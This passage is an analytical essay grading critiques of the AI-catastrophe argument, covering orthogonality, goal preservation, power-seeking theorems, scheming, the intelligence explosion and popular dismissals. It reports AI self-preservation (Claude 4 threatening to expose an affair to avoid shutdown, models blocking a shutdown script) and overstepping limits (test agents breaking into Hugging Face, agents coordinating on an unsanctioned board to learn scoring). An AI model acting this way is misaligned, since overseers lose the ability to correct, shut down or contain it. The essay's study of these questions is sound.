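Olle Häggström, a mathematician who had commented on their draft, replied within a few months. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), he argues that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. For example, a superintelligent machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible might be prompted to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It needs a standard of "better", and its only standard is the number of paperclips. By that standard, changing its goal is almost always a mistake, so the machine can reflect on its goal and still keep it.

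The same reasoning explains why the Go-playing machine seems to lack certain thoughts. It can consider the idea that killing all humans has negative utility, but it rejects the idea as false because it measures utility in games of Go won. Häggström compares this idea to the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. A more intelligent being is less likely to believe that claim, and nobody would call its disbelief a gap in its intelligence.

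Häggström acknowledges that his reply could fail if there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover and that would compel anyone who knew them to act accordingly. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, the paperclip machine would reform itself, and he admits that his defense had assumed otherwise, with "a bit of circularity". He doubts that it holds but isn't certain, so he thinks the possibility lowers the risk without removing it.

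In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, the philosopher Leonard Dung also answers Müller and Cannon by name. Under the orthogonality thesis, intelligence is independent of final goals, but it need not be independent of moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write excellent ethics papers and have no interest in behaving ethically.

Dung then takes on the hope that moral knowledge would motivate a superintelligence. The idea has support among philosophers. In a 2020 survey, about 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics leaned toward the view that there are moral facts, and 41 percent toward internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act to be right brings some motivation or reason to do it. But some people talk fluently about morality and feel no motivation to act on it, and internalists usually say that such people aren't making genuine moral judgments. If a superintelligence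 announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalists would only conclude that it hadn't made a genuine moral judgment either, which Dung calls "not comforting."

He also says that a successful objection would need to show that a system can't acquire certain abilities without having certain goals. He sees some evidence against this in current methods, since developers can train a system to maximize almost any score, including a pointless one. Game-playing agents have learned to go around in circles forever because it earned them points. Dung leaves open whether the same is true of systems that can handle a wide range of complex real-world tasks.

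*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) offers an argument of the kind he asks for. It says that intelligence evolved to serve survival, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs, and that scenarios like the paperclip machine wrongly assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. The argument may well hold for animals, but whether it applies to machines that didn't evolve is less clear. Even if it does, an intelligence shaped around its own survival wouldn't necessarily be kind to anyone else.

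Müller and Cannon's paper is a clear example of level 3 on the scale of engagement. They take the premises from the people who hold them, grant both on a charitable reading and explain where the argument fails. They go some way toward level 4 by discussing possible repairs. But they give only a sentence or two to the possibility that became the center of Häggström's reply, that a machine would reflect on its goals and never revise them. They answer that humans sometimes revise their goals, but that is weak evidence about a machine that judges every change by a fixed goal.

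Müller and Cannon's critique is also limited because it answers Bostrom, not Carlsmith, whose report appeared in the same year. The systems that Carlsmith's Possibility premise requires need not surpass humans at everything, and they sound a lot like the "highly capable instrumental AI" that Müller and Cannon accept as a danger. Even if they are right about Bostrom, most of Carlsmith's premises are unaffected.

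Häggström and Dung both reach level 4 in return, but risk researchers don't always do so. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) presents orthogonality and instrumental convergence as the theses on which many views about superintelligence depend. A footnote cites Müller and Cannon as a critical discussion but doesn't state their objection.

### The timing problem

Häggström's machine keeps its goal because changing it would mean fewer paperclips. Bostrom and others list goal preservation among the subgoals that nearly all intelligent agents would share. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require agents to preserve their goals. If they are right, the Power-Seeking premise loses some support, because an AI with no reason to protect its goals would have one less reason to resist correction.

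In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints that day, as she should, but doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, so she isn't neglecting a goal when she doesn't paint. Southan and his co-authors conclude that she never fails to take the means to a goal she has at the time. They say only that an AI wouldn't be instrumentally irrational if it dropped its goals in this way, not that AI systems will do so.

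Southan presented *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* on LessWrong, a web forum where many risk researchers write, and got plenty of objections. One critic there says that Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and is knowingly doing something that will prevent it. The paper anticipates this as the "Delay Objection" and answers that it isn't irrational to set yourself up to fail at a goal you will no longer have when the failure comes. I doubt this will persuade many readers who share the critic's intuition, but a paper that states and answers the obvious reply is at level 4.

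Another participant put the disagreement into symbols. Let *s*ₜ be the state of the world at time *t*, and *V*ₜ the values that the agent has at that time. An agent might try to maximize either of two sums:

- Σ *V*₀(*s*ₜ), which scores every future state by the values the agent has now.
- Σ *V*ₜ(*s*ₜ), which scores each future state by the values the agent will have then.

An agent of the first type protects its present values, because it would serve them less well if its values changed. An agent of the second type would switch to very easy goals if it could. The participant thought developers would probably build the first type, because humans are roughly like that, current AI systems seem to be a bit like that, and nobody has a good plan for building very useful systems that aren't.

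Southan found this plausible, but replied that the argument no longer relies on instrumental rationality alone and so does not apply to a superintelligence radically unlike the systems we know. The participant wrote that they mostly agreed, and that their remaining disagreement was empirical and concerned the goals AI systems are likely to have. Carlsmith's argument needs only the narrower claim, because it concerns systems that people will have reasons to build.

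### Power-seeking and counting arguments

In his 2026 paper on power-seeking, Thorstad doubts that misalignment alone would make AI systems pursue power to a catastrophic degree. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but tolerable. Catastrophe requires an AI that is nearly indifferent to disempowering humanity, or one that wants something else so badly that it gives humanity's fate little weight.

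Thorstad thinks such extreme misalignment is much less likely in systems that understand morality. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, what it would do if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would give every living human tumors to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

This is reassuring about the model's understanding, but Dung distinguishes moral understanding from moral motivation, and a system can easily describe good behavior in a conversation without being motivated to behave that way. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses an experiment in which Claude 4 learned from fictional emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor called off the shutdown.

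That second paper deals with evidence about how AI systems behave. In the study Thorstad considers the most comprehensive, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models kept the script from stopping them between 88 and 95 percent of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut that rate to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the shutdown took priority over any other instruction lowered its rate to 2 percent.

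Thorstad accepts that some systems resist shutdown in some situations, but denies that they would therefore be likely to resist when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe. He notes that the experiment involved only one type of task and that nothing harmful was at stake. Most of the stubborn behavior came from a single model. Researchers at Google DeepMind also eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply, which suggests that the models may have been confused about what people wanted.

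Thorstad's answer is good, and it puts him at level 4 because he responds to the newest evidence his opponents offer. The experiment is still awkward for his claim in the power-seeking paper that systems become less likely to carry the wrong goals into new situations as they become more capable. The most capable models ignored the shutdown warning most often.

Some risk researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems would seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In a simplified version, a machine can either let itself be switched off, which is one outcome, or stay on and choose among nine others. If the ten outcomes get different scores at random, being switched off scores highest only one time in ten, so for most ways of assigning scores the machine does better by staying on. Turner and colleagues prove a much more general version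 of this result, and conjecture that capable agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

Thorstad objects with a thought experiment. He replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the machine counts sheep and which it can never leave. Dreamland contains more options than the real world, so by the logic of the theorem most machines would go there. If that's right, developers have an easy way to make AI safe. If it's wrong, because a clever machine would treat counting one sheep as much like counting another, then the number of options doesn't predict what the machine would choose.

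Thorstad also asks why anyone should treat the possible scores as equally likely. He would rather help an old lady cross the street than rob her, for example. There are many more ways to harm her than to help her, so most random shuffles of his values would make him a criminal. But his values came from his upbringing and his capacity to learn, so it isn't just luck that he doesn't harm her.

The AI researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope had made a similar objection in a 2024 essay, *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Their main target was the argument that AI systems will probably become schemers, which behave well during training to gain power later. The reasoning, which Carlsmith had examined in a 2023 report, is that far more possible goals would give a system a reason to scheme than would make it behave well sincerely, so training is likely to produce a schemer. This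 is one way to support the Alignment Difficulty premise.

Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would prove that AI can't work at all. For any set of training examples, there are vastly more ways to match them and fail on new examples than to match them and succeed. Yet neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, regularly succeed on new examples. Training strongly favors some solutions over others, so the number of bad solutions is a poor guide to which one you'll get.

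Evan Hubinger, a risk researcher at Anthropic, answered that a careful counting argument gives more weight to behaviors that training finds easily, for example because they are simple to represent inside a network, rather than treating all behaviors as equally likely. The argument then depends on whether scheming is one of those easily found behaviors. Carlsmith had put more weight on a looser version, in which he claimed only that scheming is a serious possibility because so many goals could lead to it. Belrose and Pope's essay is at level 3, and it seriously weakens the crude version of the argument, but neither side can determine what training favors by counting.

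Other philosophers have questioned instrumental convergence more directly. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, tests it with decision theory, even supposing that an AI's desires are random. According to Thorstad, Gallow finds some tendency for agents to keep their options open, but argues that disempowering humanity might close off options, since it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. Sharadin isn't satisfied with the existing accounts.

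### Growth and the intelligence explosion

Thorstad's 2024 paper concerns the speed of AI progress. The singularity hypothesis is that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. Bostrom relied on this to argue that one AI project could come to dominate the world before anyone could respond.

In Bostrom's model, the rate at which an AI's intelligence grows equals the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of doing so. If effort rises in proportion to the AI's intelligence *I* and the difficulty stays the same, then d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, where *k* is a constant. This is exponential growth, like compound interest. Bostrom gets faster growth by assuming that the difficulty falls in proportion to 1/*I*, so that d*I*/d*t* = *kI*² and intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date. In his illustration, intelligence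 doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18.

Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt:

- Extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s.
- A single bottleneck can hold up everything else. If nine-tenths of a program's running time can shrink to nothing and the rest can't shrink at all, the program becomes only ten times faster.
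- Energy, money and the laws of physics set limits, as chip makers are discovering.
- Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding.

He warns against extending a curve just because it has been steep so far. For example, a famous 1960 growth model implied that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

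Thorstad then responds to the arguments in favor. The philosopher David Chalmers suggested that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent systems, and cited the difference between the computing pioneer Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad replies that this is one data point from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Bostrom pointed to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as a sign that progress doesn't get harder. But keeping up that pace from 1971 to 2014 took an eighteenfold increase in research effort.

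Thorstad states the hypothesis as its defenders do and works through their reasons one by one, so this is level 4 work. He is also clear about the limits of his critique, noting that Carlsmith and others have built arguments that don't depend on a singularity, and he commends them for it. He thinks these arguments face new difficulties, because slower progress gives people more time to react and less powerful systems would be less able to overpower everyone.

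Diminishing returns alone don't rule out an intelligence explosion. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling of AI ability doubles the amount of research AI can do, while the next doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the last. Each doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before, even though ideas are getting harder to find. If the next doubling required three times as much research, it would take 1.5 times as long, and progress would slow down. The outcome depends on whether the research AI can do grows faster than the research each doubling requires. Thorstad's examples from medicine and farming don't show which grows faster, because a new drug, unlike a more capable AI, can't help with the research that comes next.

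*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes this condition precise and adds another. AI researchers need computers to run experiments. If extra intelligence can't make up for a shortage of computers, self-improvement will stall, much as Thorstad's point about bottlenecks suggests.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) criticizes the standard economic model, in which enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Taken literally, the model implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper separately tracks the share of research tasks that AI can do and how efficiently it does them. It also warns that there is no agreed way to measure how automated AI research is or how strong the resulting feedback loop is.

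On the defenders' side, the abstract of the talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but maintains that AI systems could still improve themselves enough in a short time to matter for safety. This is a sensible fallback, and Thorstad's paper is much less effective against it.

Thorstad wrote before AI systems were doing much AI research, but by late 2026 AI companies were reporting that AI was speeding up their research. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Google DeepMind said in October that it saw no significant speed-up in its progress, though in November its chief called AI's help in building new AI a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The feedback loop therefore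 exists, but Thorstad denies that it can sustain itself through growth of several orders of magnitude, and these reports don't show that it can.

*Humanity in the Age of AI*, a skeptical paper from December 2025, has held up less well. It says that no AI system has ever shown sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement. That remains defensible if "autonomous" means without people, since people still supervise the work. It also says that training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was following its established trend with no sign of acceleration. But in November 2026 the evaluation organization METR calculated from OpenAI's data that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years.

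Besides relying on outdated facts, the paper treats the intelligence explosion as the foundation of the whole case for catastrophe. That was true of Bostrom's version but isn't true of Carlsmith's, so the paper rates level 2 against the strongest version of the case.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor came closest to providing the full alternative to the case for catastrophe that Swoboda and colleagues found missing. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. New methods may arrive quickly, but turning them into useful products takes longer, and organizations take longer still to change how they work. Hospitals and banks have good reasons to be slow, since mistakes there can have serious consequences and regulators are watching.

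Their main objection is to the Disempowerment premise. They distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment, and argue that people can limit its power even as its capability grows. They also doubt that AI would greatly outperform trained humans, particularly those using AI tools, at predicting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. They argue that such tasks have limits that extra intelligence can't overcome, which also counts against the Possibility premise.

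They find it implausible that people would hand so much power to a paperclip machine that interpreted its instructions so foolishly, because it would have failed in many less important jobs first. They discuss the reply that an AI might deliberately behave well until it had power, and treat this as an engineering problem that developers can work on with monitoring and other defenses. They reach level 4 on this point, though a risk researcher will say that calling deception an engineering problem doesn't show that engineers will solve it in time.

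The writer Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied later in 2025 that AI was already spreading unusually fast, often because employees started using it without waiting for their organizations to decide. They also argued that a very capable AI might become dangerous even if slow institutions had not adopted it.

In late 2026 the premise about slow adoption looks weakest inside the AI companies. Anthropic's estimate, if roughly right, describes a big change within six months in how the company does research. An AI lab doesn't need a regulator's permission to reorganize its research, and its staff understand the tools better than anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor could still be right about hospitals, courts and most of the economy, but the case for catastrophe depends more on what happens in the labs than on how soon other institutions adopt AI.

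### Who writes the critiques

Several of these critics worked closely with the people they criticized. Gallow wrote his draft on a fellowship from the Center for AI Safety, which campaigns about extinction risk. The timing-problem paper grew out of a reading group connected with the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, where philosophers studied threats to humanity's long-term future. Thorstad thanks an audience at the same institute. After Müller and Cannon's paper appeared, Cannon posted it on LessWrong and asked people there to find mistakes, as he explains in *is the argument that ai is an xrisk valid*.

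Some of the field's institutions helped critics write their objections. This counts in favor of the risk researchers, because a close-knit field can keep objections from getting a hearing. But the field's critics wanted scrutiny from people with no ties to it, and objections written with its help don't provide that.

These critics are a poor sample of AI risk skeptics, because someone who spends a year on a fellowship about existential risk will know the strongest version of the argument. Their papers show that a skeptic can pass the rival-engagement test, and several do so at level 4, but they don't show how many skeptics would pass. A scientist who calls AI doom absurd in an interview may have Thorstad's objections in mind, or may never have heard of Thorstad or Carlsmith.

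## Popular dismissals and the charge of science fiction

Most of the public argument against the case for catastrophe takes place in interviews, speeches and social media posts. It surged in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing a slowdown in AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX endorsed it, and many politicians, executives and scientists told reporters why they disagreed.

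Skeptics' quoted remarks are weak evidence of what they have read. A reporter can talk to someone for an hour and print only forty words, usually the rudest. Yann LeCun, who says that an AI takeover is science fiction, has argued about the subject at length with Stuart Russell, so he knows the case for it. The levels of engagement below apply to the remarks, not to the people who made them.

### Hoaxes and hidden motives

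On September 14, President Donald Trump posted that AI "taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad, is a HOAX". ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that he also said only China was happy about the conspiracy against AI, and that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes another post, which calls the idea that "Robots will be marching into our Cities" part of the hoax. Carlsmith's six premises don't mention robots. The posts apply the label "hoax" to a film plot, which is level 1.

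Trump's tone soon changed. *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’* (Hong, 2026) reports that Trump announced plans for an "AI Force" and an AI "czar" on September 19. In early November, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" need careful management, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". These statements are all about how much to regulate, and a president could make them whether or not he thought the case for catastrophe had any merit.

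In September Trump also asked, reasonably, when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. The simplest answer is that they mean what they say, but other skeptics have suggested different explanations. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that Trump's AI adviser David Sacks blames a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex", and that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested the latest alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the elections and to competition from open-source AI. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told CBS that the people spreading the warnings "must be doing it for ulterior reasons", then said he didn't know their motives.

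Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, interviewed Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, for the French newspaper Libération. Jordan thinks the AI companies want an excuse for their shareholders once they are publicly traded, since a company that misses its targets can say it was busy saving humanity. LeCun disagrees about the effect on business. He told Fortune that the warnings are "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", as reported in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He blames effective altruism, a philosophical movement concerned with threats to humanity, and he called Amodei "completely deluded".

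These explanations are hard to believe together. If the warnings are terrible for business, greed is a poor explanation for why companies issue them. A deluded person sincerely believes the warnings, unlike a participant in a psyop. None of the explanations bears on whether AI systems would seek power.

Skeptics have interests too. Nvidia's chips run much of the AI industry, and its shares fell 3.4 percent on September 14 as investors worried that a slowdown would reduce spending. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, took a call from Trump on stage at a conference that same day and agreed with him, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026). Huang's financial interest doesn't show that he is wrong, just as stock options don't show that Anthropic's employees are wrong.

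Huang's position is more moderate than the headlines suggest. At the same conference, he called Coxon courageous and said the panic had created a false choice between speed and safety. He told CBS that concerns about AI safety are legitimate and that companies should assign engineers to safety and verification. He is therefore a technical optimist who disputes Alignment Difficulty, and the reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, who also treated safety as an engineering problem, applies to him too.

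### Four meanings of "science fiction"

Jordan told Libération that superintelligence isn't absurd, but is "a science-fiction term". A skeptic who calls the case for catastrophe science fiction could mean that the idea comes from stories, that vivid stories seem more probable than they are, that there is no evidence for the idea, or that the technology is a long way off. All of these except the first are arguments.

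H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel published in 1914. The physicist Leo Szilard read it in 1932 and worked out the principle of a nuclear chain reaction the next year. But Wells also wrote about a time machine and an invisible man, and neither exists. An idea's appearance in a novel doesn't show whether it will come true, so a critic has to look at the details.

The charge also long predates the current wave of warnings. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quotes the conclusions of a 2009 panel set up by AAAI, an association of AI researchers. The panel was skeptical of "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors", including the idea of an intelligence explosion. It had reviewed earlier writings on the subject, but because it grouped futurists with science-fiction authors, it is hard to tell whose argument the panel rejected.

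The complaint about vividness is a real argument, supported by good psychology. In the early 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave a higher probability, which can't be right, because the break in relations happens in every case where both events happen. The invasion made the story easier to imagine. A detailed account of how AI takes over could mislead people in the same way.

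Michael Shermer, the founder of the Skeptics Society, made a version of this argument when he said that doomsday scenarios depend on a long series of ifs, and that the apocalypse won't happen if any one of them fails. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) reply in *AI Risk Skepticism* that this is incorrect because AI is already harmful and will get more dangerous as it improves. This doesn't answer Shermer, because today's harms don't make it any more likely that every step in the series will hold.

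Carlsmith has a much better answer, because he gives each step its own probability and multiplies them, which is the standard protection against being carried away by a story. A skeptic can still say that his probabilities are too high, perhaps because the story influenced them. A risk researcher can reply that multiplying along one route leaves out other routes to the same disaster. Stories could also bias people in the other direction, since those who have seen many films about killer robots may find it hard to take seriously a danger that looks like a helpful office assistant.

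Huang made the complaint about evidence most clearly. When the podcaster Ezra Klein asked him about Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes societal collapse, Huang answered that the figure "is not grounded on science" and that coming from a scientist doesn't make it scientific (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). Huang is right about that. Hinton had told CNN in August that estimates like his amount to a "wild guess", because there isn't enough evidence to calculate precise probabilities.

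It doesn't follow that the probability is low, because if nobody can calculate it, nobody can calculate that it's negligible. Huang had told CBS three days earlier that there was "a 0% chance" of the world ending in 2030. He was answering a claim people had really made, since Coxon had said that employees of AI companies believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. But the remark is only at level 2, because Carlsmith's date is 2070 and a person could agree with Huang about 2030 and still accept Carlsmith's argument.

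There is also some evidence to argue about. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun has "zero concerns" about this. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Fortune, and he blamed OpenAI for badly designed sandboxes, the sealed-off environments where developers test AI systems. Jordan also blames bad engineering, saying OpenAI was running "rather stupid experiments" that let the agents do as they liked and encouraged them. Chemical engineers, he says, would never allow explosions just to see how bad they could get.

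This objection is reasonable. If the experimenters encouraged the behavior, the incident is weaker evidence of what agents do without encouragement. But a leaky sandbox explains only how the agents got out, not why they tried to. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. This resembles the case of the machine that flipped over a Lego brick to earn its reward, though on a much larger scale.

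LeCun and the risk researchers could both be right about Hugging Face. LeCun calls the recent incidents "totally preventable", and he is probably right that better sandboxes would have stopped these agents. But the case for catastrophe concerns later systems that may be better than their developers at finding leaks, and his description doesn't necessarily apply to those.

LeCun's remarks in Seoul on October 12 were mostly about how far away the technology is. 박 (2026) reports in Korean, in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, that he called an AI takeover just science fiction because current AI isn't clever enough to control humanity. He thinks that outside mathematics and software development, it only plays back knowledge people already have. He also said that AI improves gradually and in many separate fields, so a system with superhuman powers can't suddenly appear and rule over us.

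The exception for mathematics and software is a big one, since AI is made of both. Gradual progress could also still produce powerful AI. Carlsmith puts little weight on a sudden jump and asks what will be possible by 2070, so a remark about current systems and sudden jumps is at level 2. Yampolskiy adds that plenty of time would help only if making AI safe takes less time than making it powerful, and nobody knows whether it does.

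Skeptics have also compared fear of superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote a good reply: nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies are spending huge sums on more capable AI. A closer comparison would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe.

Of these speakers, Jordan comes closest to engaging an actual argument. By his account, Hinton believes that we have worked out how the brain operates and can reproduce it in silicon. We could then copy it as often as we liked and pool what the copies learn, which would lead to exponential growth and finally superintelligence. Jordan says that "none of the steps in this argument is credible". Level 3 requires a critic to set out the argument's steps and give a reason for rejecting at least one of them. Jordan sets out the steps but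 gives no such reason in the interview. One step seems credible, since developers copy trained models all the time. Carlsmith's premises also don't depend on imitating the brain.

### The distraction argument

Other popular objections don't rely on calling AI risk science fiction. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct three of them from newspapers, interviews and blogs, and state their premises. The philosophers were more interested in the logic than in exact interpretation, so their reconstructions don't always match what any particular critic believes. The seven aren't neutral outsiders either, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published an open letter in 2023 calling for a six-month pause in AI development.

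The distraction argument is the usual one among present-harm critics, and it runs like this:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, helps companies steer public debate toward future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate their proposals on future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI does today.
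3. Therefore, it distracts from the real harms that AI does today.

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* argued along these lines, as did the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch. Gebru questioned the credibility of people who invest heavily in AI and then warn about it, and Kaltheuner wanted attention on misinformation, biased systems and privacy. Thorstad, who knows the case for catastrophe well, has also defended a version of this argument on his blog.

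Swoboda and colleagues think the evidence for the first premise is poor. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than talk of extinction does. Industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if the argument were right. They also cite a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who found that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown while worries about extinction spread.

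The events of September 2026 make the premise look weaker in some respects. Technology stocks fell after Amodei's essay because investors expected less spending. The executives were also asking for government oversight. Jordan calls those requests theater, and he may be right. But executives did dominate the discussion, as the present-harm critics say.

Even if the distraction argument is sound, its conclusion is only about attention. A town council might spend all winter arguing about whether a dam will burst and forget to repair the roads, but the dam may still be cracked. A critic can make the distraction argument without denying any of Carlsmith's premises. An article that makes it and says nothing about the case for catastrophe is therefore at level 0, which is not a fault in an article about priorities.

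A critic who concludes that extinction should receive no attention at all needs a further premise about its probability, because how much attention a danger deserves depends partly on how likely it is. Critics often offer only a word like "speculative" in place of that premise, which puts the article at level 1.

Some critics also give a reason. In a 2024 interview with El País, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said that the focus on existential threats takes attention away from more important things, and that she didn't believe a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. The second claim is very close to Müller and Cannon's objection. She disputed in one sentence a premise that philosophers have spent whole papers on, but she didn't answer the reply that a system can understand morality and be unmoved by it.

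### Human frailty

Several of the experts Swoboda and colleagues cite think that human error, greed and malice are more dangerous than superintelligent machines. One of them, Sharkey, blames "the natural stupidity of believing the hype" for many of the risks. Others expect harm from systems that do what people told them to do instead of what people should have told them. As an argument against spending much effort on AI takeover, it goes roughly as follows:

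1. AI can pose an existential risk only if human frailty plays a part.
2. If so, people can reduce the risk by reducing the relevant kinds of frailty.
3. People have good reasons to do that anyway.
4. If people can reduce the risk this way and have good reasons to do so anyway, there is little need to devote significant resources to scenarios of superintelligence or AI takeover.
5. Therefore, there is little need to devote significant resources to those scenarios.

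Swoboda and colleagues challenge the idea that frailty always plays a part, since scattered groups of researchers could each behave sensibly and still produce something dangerous when somebody combines their work. A defender can answer that failing to coordinate is also a human frailty. But if every possible mistake counts as frailty, the premise means only that disasters involve mistakes, and it can't be used to decide which mistakes to prevent. Finding out would require studying the takeover scenarios, and the argument's conclusion is that such study is unnecessary.

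The frailty argument also conflicts less with Carlsmith's than it seems to. His Incentives premise is about people who have strong reasons to build and deploy risky systems. Swoboda and colleagues count a failure to give AI the right values as a frailty in design, and Alignment Difficulty predicts that failure. Anyone who took the frailty argument seriously would want more research on how to avoid that failure.

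The argument is therefore at level 2. It rebuts the idea that a machine would turn evil on its own, which few informed risk researchers believe. They worry that ordinary people will make an ordinary mistake and that the system will then resist correction. Human frailty explains how the mistake happens, but it doesn't show that people would be able to correct it.

### "Don't build one"

The checkpoints argument accepts that a superintelligence could exist and could have goals that conflict with ours. It says that people will still have several chances to stop it:

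- They can decide not to build it.
- They can keep control of the resources it needs.
- They can avoid creating a fully automated economy.
- They can keep it away from weapons of mass destruction.
- They can switch it off if it becomes threatening.

On this view, each checkpoint gives people an opportunity to intervene, so they can prevent an existential disaster by making the right choices.

Blake Richards and colleagues offered a detailed version in the magazine *Noema* in 2023. They argued that a superintelligence would need people for energy, chips and data centers, as we need plants for oxygen, and so would want to preserve us. This is level 3 work, because it takes the machine's supposed desire for resources and argues that it leads to cooperation. But the comparison with plants offers little reassurance, because people also fence plants in, breed them and cut them down. Humanity could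 survive on those terms and still have lost its power permanently, which is what the Disempowerment premise describes.

In 2016 Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, dismissed the danger by asking whether people wouldn't notice that a computer was trying to exterminate them and turn it off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, although he was worried mainly about malicious use.

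Swoboda and colleagues reply that all the checkpoints after the creation of a superintelligence rest on underestimating it. They argue that it could make money on financial markets, persuade people to help, hack into weapons systems and store copies of itself in many places. They derive most of this from Bostrom's very demanding definition of superintelligence. Their reply is strong if such a system exists, but it doesn't settle what would happen with the weaker systems in Carlsmith's argument. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power is also relevant, because a very clever system might still lack access to what it needs.

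The most promising checkpoint is the decision not to build the machine at all, and Steven Pinker made this case most briefly. He wrote that one can always imagine a "Doomsday Computer" that is malevolent, all-powerful, always on and tamperproof, and that the straightforward way to deal with it is "don't build one."

Pinker's remark addresses a premise that the case for catastrophe needs, which is that someone will build dangerous systems. If nobody does, the later premises don't apply. The remark therefore gets near level 3, although "malevolent" is an unfair description of the machines in the argument, which are merely indifferent to us.

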